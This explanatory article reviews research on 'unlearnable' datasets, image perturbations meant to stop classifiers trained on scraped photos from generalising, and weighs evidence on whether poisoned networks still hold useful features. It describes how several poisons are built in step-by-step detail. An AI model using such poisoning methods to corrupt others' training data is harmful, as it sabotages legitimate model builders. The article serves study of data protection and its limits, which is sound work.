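# Does data poisoning remove learnable information from training sets?

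## What does it mean to make a training set unlearnable?

An unlearnable dataset is a collection of labelled examples, usually photographs, whose owner has altered every item so that a neural network trained on the collection does badly on unaltered data. The alterations are too faint for people to notice. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) named the idea in *Unlearnable Examples*. They wanted a selfie that would still serve as a profile picture but would be worthless for training. Researchers also call such a collection a poisoned dataset, which is a more neutral term because it is disputed whether anything in the collection has become unlearnable.

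The technique is a response to worries about scraping, the automatic collection of material from the web. *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (2021) gives the example of Clearview AI, a company that takes photographs from social media sites to train facial recognition for mass surveillance. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, cite a press report of a company that acquired more than three billion face images. The technique can serve commercial interests as well as privacy. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, point out that a social media company could perturb its users' pictures before displaying them, which would keep rivals from training on the data while the company could still use it.

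In some papers, the "attacker" is the person who alters the pictures, and in others it is the company that trains on them. The terms "data owner" and "trainer" avoid this confusion.

### Training, testing and the two parts of a network

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and produces a score for each possible class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The scores depend on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In most of this research, training starts from random parameters and changes them step by step to lower the *loss*, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Researchers then measure test accuracy, the share of correct answers on pictures not used in training. A network can fit its training set almost perfectly and still fail on the test set, which is the outcome the data owner hopes for.

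Most of the evidence comes from experiments on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset. It holds 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The test set has exactly 1,000 pictures per class, so random guessing scores 10%. The usual network is ResNet-18, an 18-layer member of the family introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Fowl and colleagues report that it scores 94.56% on unaltered CIFAR-10, and Zhu and colleagues report 94.45%.

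All the layers of ResNet-18 except the last form its *feature extractor*, which turns the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 picture into 512 numbers called features. The last layer, the *classification head*, produces the answer by computing a weighted sum of the features for each class. The classifier is $f(x) = h(g(x))$, where $g$ is the feature extractor and $h$ is the head. For ten classes the head needs only 5,120 weights, while *Lecture Notes* (2023), an introduction to network architectures, puts the whole network at over 10 million parameters. Nearly everything the network has learned about how things look is therefore in $g$.

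### Poisoning that lowers accuracy on everything

Only poisoning that degrades a model on all inputs bears on whether a dataset still contains learnable information. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey that sorts poisoning by its aim, calls this kind indiscriminate, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls it availability poisoning. Much of the research on data poisoning concerns two other kinds, which leave ordinary accuracy high. A backdoor makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a picture contains a particular trigger pattern, and targeted poisoning causes errors on a few chosen test items.

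Within that kind, unlearnable datasets are a special case. The labels stay correct (a frog remains a "frog"), and the owner alters every item.

The requirement to alter every item matters a good deal. Huang and colleagues poisoned 80% of CIFAR-10, left the other 20% clean, and found that ResNet-18 still reached 86.85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 19.93% only when they poisoned the whole set. Training on the clean 20% alone gave 84.30%, so they concluded that the poisoned part had stayed unlearnable. That is roughly right, but at every proportion they tried, training on the mixture gave accuracy between 0.4 and 2.9 points higher than training on its clean part alone. This gain is far smaller than 40,000 clean images should add, and some of it may be variation between runs, but the poisoned images' contribution is not obviously zero.

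### The problem the data owner tries to solve

The clean training set consists of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of picture and label. The data owner publishes $(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$ instead, where $\delta_i$ is the perturbation. A *perturbation budget* $\epsilon$ limits its size, usually by requiring $\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. The usual budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale of each colour channel, about 3% of the range. Huang and colleagues took this figure from earlier work on adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that make a trained network err), which treats changes of this size as invisible. Not every poison keeps to this limit. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) compares eleven poisoned datasets, including one that limits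 the overall size of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel, and another that changes a single pixel by any amount.

A perturbation can be *class-wise*, meaning the same for every item of a class ($\delta_i = \delta_{y_i}$), or *sample-wise*, meaning separate for each item. CIFAR-10 needs ten class-wise perturbations or 50,000 sample-wise ones. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the class-wise form was slightly stronger, reducing ResNet-18's test accuracy to 16.42%, but they warn that it is also easier to expose.

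Faint noise as such does little harm. Random noise within the 8/255 budget left the network of Fowl and colleagues at 90.52%, and Zhu and colleagues measured 94.11% with random perturbations. (Give every picture of a class the *same* random pattern and the noise does work, Huang and colleagues found, though a trainer can escape it by stopping early.) The owner therefore has to choose the perturbations with some care. Fowl and colleagues and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues state the choice as a problem with two levels:

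$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta(\delta)),\,y)\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the bottom. The lower line describes the trainer, who finds the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the poisoned pictures. These parameters depend on the perturbations, so they are written $\theta(\delta)$. The upper line describes the owner, who chooses perturbations from $\Delta$, the set of all perturbations within the budget, to maximize the resulting network's expected loss on clean data drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$.

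Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network. Fowl and colleagues explain that a single update to $\delta$ would require running the whole of training and then differentiating back through it. Published methods therefore approximate the problem or replace it with an easier one. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) sorts them into three families: some alternate between the two levels, taking a few steps on each, some choose perturbations that make the training loss small, and some adapt the method used to create adversarial examples. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that several methods described as "two-level" actually alternate between two minimisations.

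Poisons come without a proof that they are optimal, so researchers evaluate them by training a network on the poisoned set and measuring its accuracy on clean test images. The methods work by this measure. The nine that Zhu and colleagues compared lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.45% to between about 10% and 24%.

The formula is narrower than the word "unlearnable", though. Its upper line contains the loss of the whole classifier, including the head, but no term for the information in the features $g(x)$. In its lower line, the trainer minimises the loss on the pictures as received, so the formula doesn't cover a trainer who does something else with them.

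### Three claims in one word

To call a dataset unlearnable can mean any of the following:

- The model trained on it predicts badly on clean data.
- The features inside that model hold nothing useful for classifying clean data.
- The poisoned data themselves hold nothing useful, whatever a trainer does with them.

The literature does not keep these meanings separate. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the technique as both preventing models from learning useful representations and degrading their performance, as though the one followed from the other. Huang and colleagues define their goal modestly, as accuracy no better than guessing on normal test examples, but their subtitle makes the stronger claim that the data are "unexploitable".

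Low test accuracy shows only that the model predicts badly. Suppose the feature extractor has learned some features that respond to the perturbation and others that respond to wings and wheels. In the poisoned training set, the perturbation alone may predict the label, so the head can put nearly all its weight on the perturbation features. Clean pictures lack the perturbation, so the head's outputs on them are nearly meaningless, even though other features still respond to wings and wheels. A new head on the same feature extractor could use those features, and researchers test for this by fitting one on a few clean pictures (last-layer retraining). In discussing privacy, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues make the general point that a model may predict badly and still contain usable information about the original data.

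Test accuracy well below chance is a sign that some learnable information remains. One poison from Fowl and colleagues reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 6.25%. If the network's answers were unrelated to the content of the pictures, it would score about 10% on a test set with ten equal classes, give or take 0.3 points for 10,000 pictures. To score as low as 6.25%, its answers must depend on the true class, so its features must contain some information about the class, even though that dependence lowers its accuracy.

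Even if the features really were empty, that would show only what one training recipe had extracted from the data, and another recipe might extract more. Huang and colleagues tested their own poison against four kinds of data augmentation, which randomly alters pictures during training. The best reached 58.51% accuracy, compared with about 20% for their standard recipe. They took this as a sign that the poison is fairly robust, which is reasonable if the aim is to spoil a commercial product. But the result is also evidence that the poison left learnable information in the data, because the additional 38 points came from the same poisoned dataset.

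Taken literally, the claim that the data hold nothing useful is false, because the owner requires that people can still recognise what each picture shows, such as a frog. Huang and colleagues make this point when they contrast their aim with privacy methods that obscure information. But a person who recognises the frog learned what frogs look like elsewhere, so this doesn't show whether a network could learn it from the poisoned pictures. Testing the claim requires specifying which training procedures count and how much outside help, such as clean pictures or a network trained on other data, they may use.

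The distinction matters in facial recognition, where systems often discard the head and compare features directly. Huang and colleagues poisoned the pictures of 50 people in a training set that also contained clean pictures of 10,525 others. The classifier then recognised those 50 only 16% of the time. But the network still did well at judging whether two photographs of them showed the same person, because the clean faces had been enough to train a good feature extractor. Huang and colleagues concluded that stopping a feature extractor from learning is much harder than spoiling a classifier. When they poisoned every face, the network's AUC on the comparison task fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the network had not learned useful facial features, but it is not quite conclusive, because the comparison used the whole feature vector,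 and a few dominant features that track the perturbation could outweigh others that track the face.

### Why a poison has to withstand later methods

Once someone copies a picture from the web, the data owner can no longer change the perturbation in that copy, but a trainer can keep the copy and choose a method years later. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) bases its case on this asymmetry. The usual arms race, in which each side responds to the other's last move, doesn't arise because new poisons don't protect old pictures. A trainer who finds a method that defeats last year's poison can apply it to last year's pictures and ignore everything newer. If the information is still in the data, the poison protects it only as long as nobody finds a way to extract it.

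Perturbations meant to protect face pictures have already failed against some newer recognition systems. Fawkes, a free tool for perturbing one's own photographs, came out in July 2020 and had 500,000 downloads by April 2021. By then it no longer worked against trainers who switched to MagFace, a recognition model published in March 2021. LowKey, a similar tool from January 2021, failed against a system that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built on CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released that same month. These tools protect one person at a time against networks that learn most of their features from other people's pictures, so the trainer's task is easier than with a fully poisoned dataset. In both cases, though, the owner can't revise the data after releasing it. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective perturbations, finds that researchers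 still test most of them against trainers who adapt little or not at all.

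## How do the poisons stop a network from generalising?

Of the methods used instead of solving the two-level problem, some make the training loss small, some make it large, and some involve no optimisation, yet they all lower test accuracy sharply. The leading explanation is that all these perturbations are *shortcuts*, patterns that predict the label in the training set but not in clean test data. Whether this explanation is right depends on how each method builds its perturbations.

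### Error-minimising noise

Training changes a network's parameters along the gradient of the loss, so a picture whose loss is already near zero hardly changes them. Huang and colleagues wanted to put every picture in that state. Their method looks for perturbations that make the loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i)$$

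Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of a source network, which the owner uses only to make the noise. Both minimisations lower the same loss, and a network with enough training could lower it without any help from the perturbations. The procedure therefore trains the network only a little at a time. For sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10 it runs as follows:

1. Start with a ResNet-18 whose parameters are random.
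2. Train it for ten steps on the pictures with their current perturbations.
3. Hold the network fixed and go through the whole training set, changing each perturbation in 20 small steps. Each step moves every pixel value by a tenth of the budget in the direction that lowers the loss, and clipping keeps the total within 8/255.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed pictures.

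The class-wise version keeps one running perturbation per class, adjusts it once for each picture, and stops when the error falls below 10%. In both versions the source network is nearly untrained, so a perturbation can lower its loss only through features that such a network responds to, which probably favours simple patterns.

The trainer's network has to learn something from the poisoned pictures, because it starts from its own random parameters rather than the source network's, and its loss is high until it does. Huang and colleagues' explanation, that the model finds "nothing" to learn in such pictures, is therefore incomplete. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested what the network learns by moving each perturbation onto a different, randomly chosen picture and counting an answer as correct if it matched the perturbation's original label. A network trained on clean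 pictures scored 9.97%, which is chance. One trained on error-minimising noise scored 48.97%, so it had learned the noise and answered according to it about half the time, even though the picture underneath usually showed something else.

Error-minimising noise has a known weakness. Adversarial training, in which the trainer perturbs the inputs at each step to raise the loss, stops a model from relying on small patterns. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* traces the failure to the fact that the noise does not lower the loss that adversarial training minimises. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) therefore adds a third level to the problem:

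$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta_i}\;\max_{\eta_i}\;\mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i+\eta_i;\theta),\,y_i)$$

The new variable $\eta_i$ is the perturbation that the trainer will add, and $\delta_i$ has to keep the loss low despite it, which produces a pattern that small changes do not erase. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, compared the two kinds of noise under adversarial training with changes of up to 2/255. The network reached 87.04% accuracy when trained on data with plain error-minimising noise and 29.01% with the robust kind. The robust noise took them about 15 hours to generate, and the plain noise less than half an hour. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023), a later variant of the robust method, trains the noise against random perturbations instead.

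### Error-maximising noise

Fowl and colleagues do the opposite. They train a network on clean data, fix its parameters at $\theta^*$, and perturb each picture so that this network gets it wrong. In the untargeted version any wrong answer will do. In the class-targeted version every class has an assigned wrong class, $g(y)$, and the owner solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,g(y_i))$$

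If $g$ sends "dog" to "cat", every dog picture gets a perturbation that makes the fixed network classify it as "cat", but it keeps the label "dog". These are ordinary adversarial examples, optimised unusually thoroughly. Fowl and colleagues used 250 optimisation steps, whereas Huang and colleagues had tried sample-wise error-maximising noise with 20 and found that networks still learned from the data.

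The perturbations contain real features of the wrong class. A network trained on the poisoned dog pictures learns that cat features go with the label "dog". Accuracy can then fall below chance because the network calls clean cats dogs at test time. Fowl and colleagues found that the poisoned networks confused exactly the pairs of classes that the perturbations had linked. When they gave each poisoned picture the label that the fixed network assigned to it, so that pictures with cat features were labelled "cat", accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

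The new labels might have helped only because they passed on the fixed network's decision rule. To check this, Fowl and colleagues had the same network label pictures of house numbers, but training on those did not give comparable accuracy. So the perturbations do hold information about animals and vehicles, under the wrong labels. A trainer can't correct the labels this way without the fixed network, but the result shows that not every poison is meaningless noise.

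A network can still train on data that contains these poisons. ResNet-18 fitted 99.99% of the poisoned images, but when Fowl and colleagues removed the perturbations, it classified only 6.16% of the same images correctly.

On the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, networks reached 36.63% accuracy when trained on the untargeted version and only 1.45% when trained on the class-targeted version. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted perturbations push most pictures towards a few wrong classes. Such a perturbation is only weakly related to the true label, so a network gains little by learning it. If Fowl and colleagues are right, a perturbation does more harm the better it identifies the label, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

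### Neural tangent generalisation attacks

Neither kind of noise uses the owner's actual objective, which is a high loss on clean data *after* training. Yuan and Wu's neural tangent generalisation attacks (2021) return to that objective but replace the trainer's network with one whose training has a formula. As Liu and colleagues describe the method, its stand-in is the neural tangent kernel, which models the training of a class of very wide networks. The kernel $K$ measures how much a training step on one picture changes the output for another. For such a network, with a squared loss and an initial output of zero, the prediction after training for time $t$ at learning rate $\eta$ is

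$$f_t(x) = K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta K(X,X)t}\big)\,Y$$

where $X$ is the set of poisoned pictures and $Y$ their labels. The formula contains no training loop, so the owner can differentiate it with respect to the perturbations and raise the loss on clean pictures directly.

This poison comes closer to the stated problem than any other here, but it is one of the weaker ones. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* reports that ResNet-18 still reached 33.29% test accuracy, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) report 40.78%. One likely reason is that networks of ordinary width do not train quite as the kernel predicts.

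### The shortcut explanation

*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, found that the perturbations from several different poisoning methods are *linearly separable*, or nearly so. Points are linearly separable if a linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum of pixel values per class, can sort them without error. The researchers gave each perturbation the label of its picture, then fitted a linear classifier to the perturbations alone. It fitted 100% of the perturbations from neural tangent attacks, error-minimising noise and class-targeted error-maximising noise, and 91.5% of those from untargeted error-maximising noise. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the same classifier reached only 49.9%.

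Yu and colleagues concluded from this that the poisons act as shortcuts. Image classifiers are known to take shortcuts in natural data. For example, some recognise cows largely by the grass behind them and fail when the grass is gone. A poison deliberately adds the same type of shortcut, but makes it too faint to see. The perturbation is much easier to classify than the picture, so a network can lower its loss by learning the perturbation and has little left to gain from learning what the animal looks like.

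Separability might still be a by-product of optimisation rather than the cause of the harm. To test this, Yu and colleagues made perturbations that were separable by design, without using a network or any pictures. They assigned each class a corner of a 25-dimensional cube and drew a random point near that corner for every picture in the class. They turned each of the point's 25 numbers into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, arranged the patches into a 40 by 40 square, cropped it to 32 by 32 and reduced its intensity until it was faint. Generating the perturbations for all of CIFAR-10 took less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed pictures scored 13.54%.

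A useful shortcut must survive the trainer's random crops and flips as well as being linearly separable. Yu and colleagues concluded that separability is sufficient for a successful poison, but in their own ablation experiment, they drew a separate number for every pixel instead of using patches, and test accuracy stayed high, so the poison failed. The crops and flips move a picture by a few pixels, which scrambles a pixel-by-pixel pattern but leaves most of an 8-pixel patch where it was.

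The shortcut can be as small as one pixel. Wu and colleagues change one pixel per picture, with no limit on the size of the change, and use the same position and colour for all pictures of a class. For each class they try all 1,024 positions with the eight colours whose red, green and blue values are each zero or maximal. They keep the combination with the highest ratio of average change to variance of change, so that the pixel differs strongly and consistently from what the pictures of that class normally have there. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures scored 15.56% on the clean test set. In the test with the swapped perturbations, it predicted the class associated with the pixel 72.43% of the time.

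The one-pixel poison leaves the rest of the picture intact, and a network that Wu and colleagues had trained on clean data still classified 99.52% of the altered training pictures correctly. So there are parameters that use the ordinary content of the pictures, but training on the poisoned set does not reach them. Wu and colleagues found that when training accuracy first reached 90%, the parameters had moved much less from their random starting values on the one-pixel data than on clean data. Gradient descent tends to settle on a solution near its starting point, and the shortcut is such a solution.

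### A poison that a linear model cannot read

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, also wanted a pattern that networks would find easy, but they built it out of relations between neighbouring pixels. In an autoregressive process, each value is a weighted sum of the values before it:

$$x_t = \beta_1 x_{t-1} + \beta_2 x_{t-2} + \dots + \beta_8 x_{t-8}$$

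The owner fills the first two rows and columns of an empty grid with random numbers, then slides a 3 by 3 pixel window across it. At each position, the formula computes the ninth value from the other eight. When the grid is full, the owner discards the random border and scales the noise to a fixed overall size. Each class has its own coefficients $\beta$, with one set for each colour channel. A random search chooses them, rejecting any set that is too similar to an earlier one. The procedure involves no training or optimisation, and the same coefficients work on other ten-class datasets.

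A convolutional network can detect the resulting noise with a single small filter, even though the noise looks complicated. A filter with the weights $\beta_8, \dots, \beta_1, -1$ computes the difference between the predicted and the actual ninth value, which is exactly zero everywhere in noise generated with the same $\beta$ values. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used such filters to set the parameters of a three-layer network by hand and showed that it classified the noise perfectly. ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned pictures scored 11.75%, and its score stayed below 12% with three stronger kinds of augmentation. The filter slides over the whole picture, so it finds the pattern wherever a crop has moved it, and fading the pattern leaves the filter's response at zero.

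A linear classifier gives each pixel position a fixed weight instead of sliding a filter across the image, so it works best when some pixels are consistently brighter or darker for one class. Autoregressive noise creates almost no such differences. Its random starting values are as likely to be negative as positive, so each pattern is exactly as likely as its negative, and the average perturbation for each class is close to zero.

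This made autoregressive noise a good test of the claim about separability. In 2023 Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the linear fits on eleven poisoned datasets. For ten of them the classifier fitted all or very nearly all of the perturbations, which extends the finding of Yu and colleagues to several newer poisons. For autoregressive noise it fitted only 39.58%, less than the 53.88% it fitted for clean pictures. This poison still works, so perturbations don't have to be linearly separable to stop a network from generalising.

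Nearly all the optimised poisons are separable, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues think this is because separable perturbations are an easy solution for an optimiser to find. Class-wise perturbations are trivially separable, since there are only ten points to separate.

### The perturbation alone and the perturbation on a picture

All these fits use the perturbations alone, which the trainer never sees. Obtaining them requires subtracting the clean picture from the poisoned one. The trainer's network receives the sum, and for a linear classifier with weights $w$ the score of the sum is

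$$w\cdot(x+\delta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\delta$$

The second term, the perturbation, may separate the classes perfectly and still be lost in the first, because pictures vary over the whole brightness range and the perturbation covers only about 3% of it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore also fitted a linear classifier to the poisoned pictures. The table shows the share of the training set that the linear classifier got right in each of their two sets of fits, alongside the accuracy of a ResNet-18 that they trained in the ordinary way.

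| Training data | Linear fit, perturbations alone | Linear fit, poisoned pictures | ResNet-18 on clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 | – | 53.9% | 94.4% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | about 100% | 100% | 24.6% |
| Robust error-minimising | about 100% | 77.2% | 26.9% |
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 100% | 62.4% | 8.0% |
| Neural tangent | about 100% | 31.5% | 40.8% |
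| Autoregressive | 39.6% | 54.0% | 13.8% |
| Linearly separable patches | about 100% | 100% | 25.8% |
| One-pixel | about 100% | 100% | 15.4% |

A linear classifier sorts error-maximising perturbations without error, but it classifies only 62.4% of the pictures correctly once the perturbations are added, not much better than on clean data. The neural tangent poison's perturbations are also separable, but adding them makes the pictures less separable.

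Whether a linear classifier can separate the pictures also does not predict how much damage a poison does. The two poisons with the lowest test accuracies in the table, error-maximising and autoregressive noise, are among those it cannot separate. A linear model of the pixels does not find whatever shortcut a deep network finds in these pictures. In Yu and colleagues' account, the network has to pick out the faint pattern from the strong picture and then classify by it. A linear model can do both steps at once for the patches, the single pixel and sample-wise error-minimising noise. For the other poisons, the early layers have to pick out the pattern first.

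### Poisons built with a linear classifier

In January 2026 Liu and colleagues approached the question from the other side and built a poison with nothing but a linear classifier. Their method, perturbation-induced linearisation, first trains the classifier $f_{\text{lin}}$ on the clean pictures for 30 rounds. It then adjusts each perturbation in 30 steps to minimise

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(f_{\text{lin}}(\delta),\,y\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}\big(f_{\text{lin}}(x-\delta),\,\text{uniform}\big)$$

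with $\lambda = 0.9$. The cross-entropy term on the left makes the classifier assign the perturbation, taken alone, to the picture's own class. The term on the right is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It pushes the classifier's answer for $x-\delta$ towards equal probabilities for all classes, so that the classifier can no longer read the class from the picture. The owner publishes $x-\delta$, which contains the pattern with its sign reversed, and a deep network can learn which reversed pattern goes with which label.

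Liu and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 in 41 seconds, whereas error-maximising noise took about 11 hours. Their poison cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77%, and four other deep networks scored between 14% and 20%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, ResNet-18 scored 2.26%. The owner evidently doesn't need a deep network to spoil the training of one. The synthetic patches had already suggested this, but the new poison is more robust to changes in the trainer's augmentation. When the trainer converts the pictures to greyscale, for instance, accuracy rises to 82.79% with the patches but only to 17.01% with the new poison.

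Liu and colleagues go further and propose that all these poisons work by making deep networks behave more like linear models, which lack the capacity to learn what objects look like. They test this indirectly with a one-step adversarial attack that changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. This attack works well when a network's output varies almost linearly with its input, so they treat a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of a more linear network. An attack of size 1/255 cut accuracy from 89.73% to 45.33% for a network trained with half its data poisoned by their method, and from 87.69% to 59.69% for a comparison network trained only on clean pictures. All eight poisons they tried produced an extra drop of 9.6 to 25.4 percentage points at this attack size.

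The extra fragility is real but is weak evidence for linearity, because a network that relies on patterns as faint as 8/255 will be easy to upset with changes of about that size, whether or not it is linear. The individual results support this. Autoregressive noise, the one poison that a linear model cannot separate, produced an extra drop of 25.15 points, nearly the largest of the eight and well above the 16.40 points for the poison designed to induce linearity. Liu and colleagues also found that their poison makes a network's outputs more sensitive to its inputs in many directions, but reliance on faint patterns would explain that equally well.

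### Which parts of the shortcut account survive

For most of these poisons, there is good evidence for the central claim that networks learn to predict the label from the perturbation. Liu and colleagues repeated the swapped-perturbation test on a wider range of poisons. Networks predicted the transplanted perturbation's label 99.52% of the time for autoregressive noise, 96.60% for perturbation-induced linearisation, 94.10% for the separable patches and 88.96% for neural tangent perturbations. The exception was robust error-minimising noise, at 17.71%. Its perturbations are almost perfectly separable on their own, but the network barely responds to them when they are added to a different picture. The network may have learned some combination of noise and picture rather than the noise alone.

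The claim about linear separability is false in its strong form. A poison doesn't need to be separable, since autoregressive noise works without it. Separability isn't sufficient either, as the failed pixel-by-pixel noise shows, and a separable pattern that works as a shortcut for one network can be nearly harmless to another. In a 2022 comparison by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, class-wise random noise, which is separable by definition, reduced ResNet-18 to 18.45% accuracy, but VGG-19, another convolutional network, still reached 81.98% on the same data, and EfficientNet reached 86.89%.

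In their 2023 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest calling effective perturbations "simple" instead of linearly separable. That seems right if "simple" means easy for the particular network to learn with the training recipe actually used. Otherwise the explanation is circular, since any poison could be called simple once it had worked. Learning speed gives an independent measure of simplicity, and *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) links that speed to how well a poison works. It also reports that the error-maximising poison does less harm when the trainer stops after fewer epochs (passes through the training set), so even a strong poison needs time to take effect.

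Liu and colleagues compared the gradient from clean pictures with the gradient from their poisoned versions during training on the poisoned set. A cosine similarity of 1 means that both gradients push the parameters in the same direction, and 0 means that the directions are unrelated. For error-minimising noise, the similarity was already −0.117 in the first epoch. For autoregressive noise, it was 1.000 in the first two epochs and 0.971 in the fourth, and it reached about zero only in the tenth. Error-maximising noise behaved similarly, with a similarity of 0.936 in the third epoch and about zero by the ninth.

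Liu and colleagues use the later values, near zero, to explain why a partly poisoned dataset still trains a good model. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is poisoned and the two gradients are perpendicular, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on the clean part by

$$\Delta L_c = -\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2$$

so the poisoned pictures slow the learning from clean pictures but do not otherwise interfere with it. Their derivation assumes perpendicular gradients throughout training, however, and the early values contradict that. A similarity so close to 1 may partly reflect some large component that all pictures share. Taken at face value, though, it means that in the first epochs a picture with autoregressive or error-maximising noise trains the network much as a clean picture would.

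In the most ambitious part of their account, Yu and colleagues write that deep models "only pick shortcuts", even when useful features lie alongside them. Their evidence is low test accuracy, which doesn't show what the feature extractor has learned. A network that learned from the pictures for several epochs before relying on the noise might still have the features it learned first.

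## Do networks trained on poisoned data still hold useful features?

In the swapped-perturbation tests, a network's predictions follow the perturbation for most poisons. Kim and Sandoval-Segura ran a similar test in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) and concluded that poisoned networks learn the perturbation "as opposed to any useful features from data".

The second half of that conclusion does not follow, because a head that relies on the noise can mask other information in the features. Checking it requires training a new head on the same features.

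### Retraining the last layer

The method comes from research on accidental shortcuts. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the birds in the standard training set are on the matching background. Networks trained on it rely on the background, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the combinations of bird and background.

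Kirichenko and colleagues also made a version in which every training bird had the matching background, much as every picture in a poisoned dataset has its perturbation. A ResNet-50 trained on this version scored 38.4% on its worst group. The same network scored 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. Its features could distinguish the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

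That network had an advantage over a poisoned one because its training started from parameters already fitted to ImageNet, which contains many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained smaller networks from scratch on "Dominoes" pictures, which have an easily learned handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to learn in the bottom half. When the top digit predicted the label in every training picture, the networks scored 0% on the worst combination of halves. A linear classifier fitted to their features could still identify the bottom half accurately if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. If it showed a car or truck from CIFAR-10, the classifier did well only when at least 1% of the training pictures broke the link between the top digit and the label.

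An unlearnable dataset is closest to that last, unfavourable case. The perturbation accompanies the label in every image, and it is much simpler than a CIFAR-10 object. So the results on natural shortcuts gave no strong reason to expect useful features in a poisoned network.

Kirichenko and colleagues used these observations to build a repair procedure called Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). They train the whole network as usual, discard the head, and fit a new one on a small dataset in which the shortcut does not predict the label. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on the standard Waterbirds data, and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for hair colour.

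A new head can only reweight the features it receives, so retraining the head can miss information that the network holds in another form. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this procedure on photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.38% to 85.84%. But some features responded to the lesion when it was alone and to the patch when there was one, and reweighting such a feature cannot separate the two responses.

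Information can also disappear before it reaches the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) fitted the new head to selected features from all layers instead of only the last. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 85.99% to 88.59%. The gain on skin-lesion images was no larger than the variation between runs, and accuracy on Waterbirds fell by about two points, so the evidence is modest.

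Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) give more direct evidence in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, using a shortcut that resembles a visible class-wise poison. They blended a handwritten digit into the corner of CIFAR-10 images, so that the digit matched the class in nearly all of them. They then trained pairs of networks, one on clean images and one on marked images. Each pair shared some layers, which learned from only one of the two versions. By varying which layers were shared, they estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the errors. No single block of layers accounted for the damage. The shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and the deep layers mostly by losing features that predict the class on clean data. A low score after last-layer retraining therefore does not prove that the whole network lacks useful features, since earlier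 layers may keep features that the last ones have dropped.

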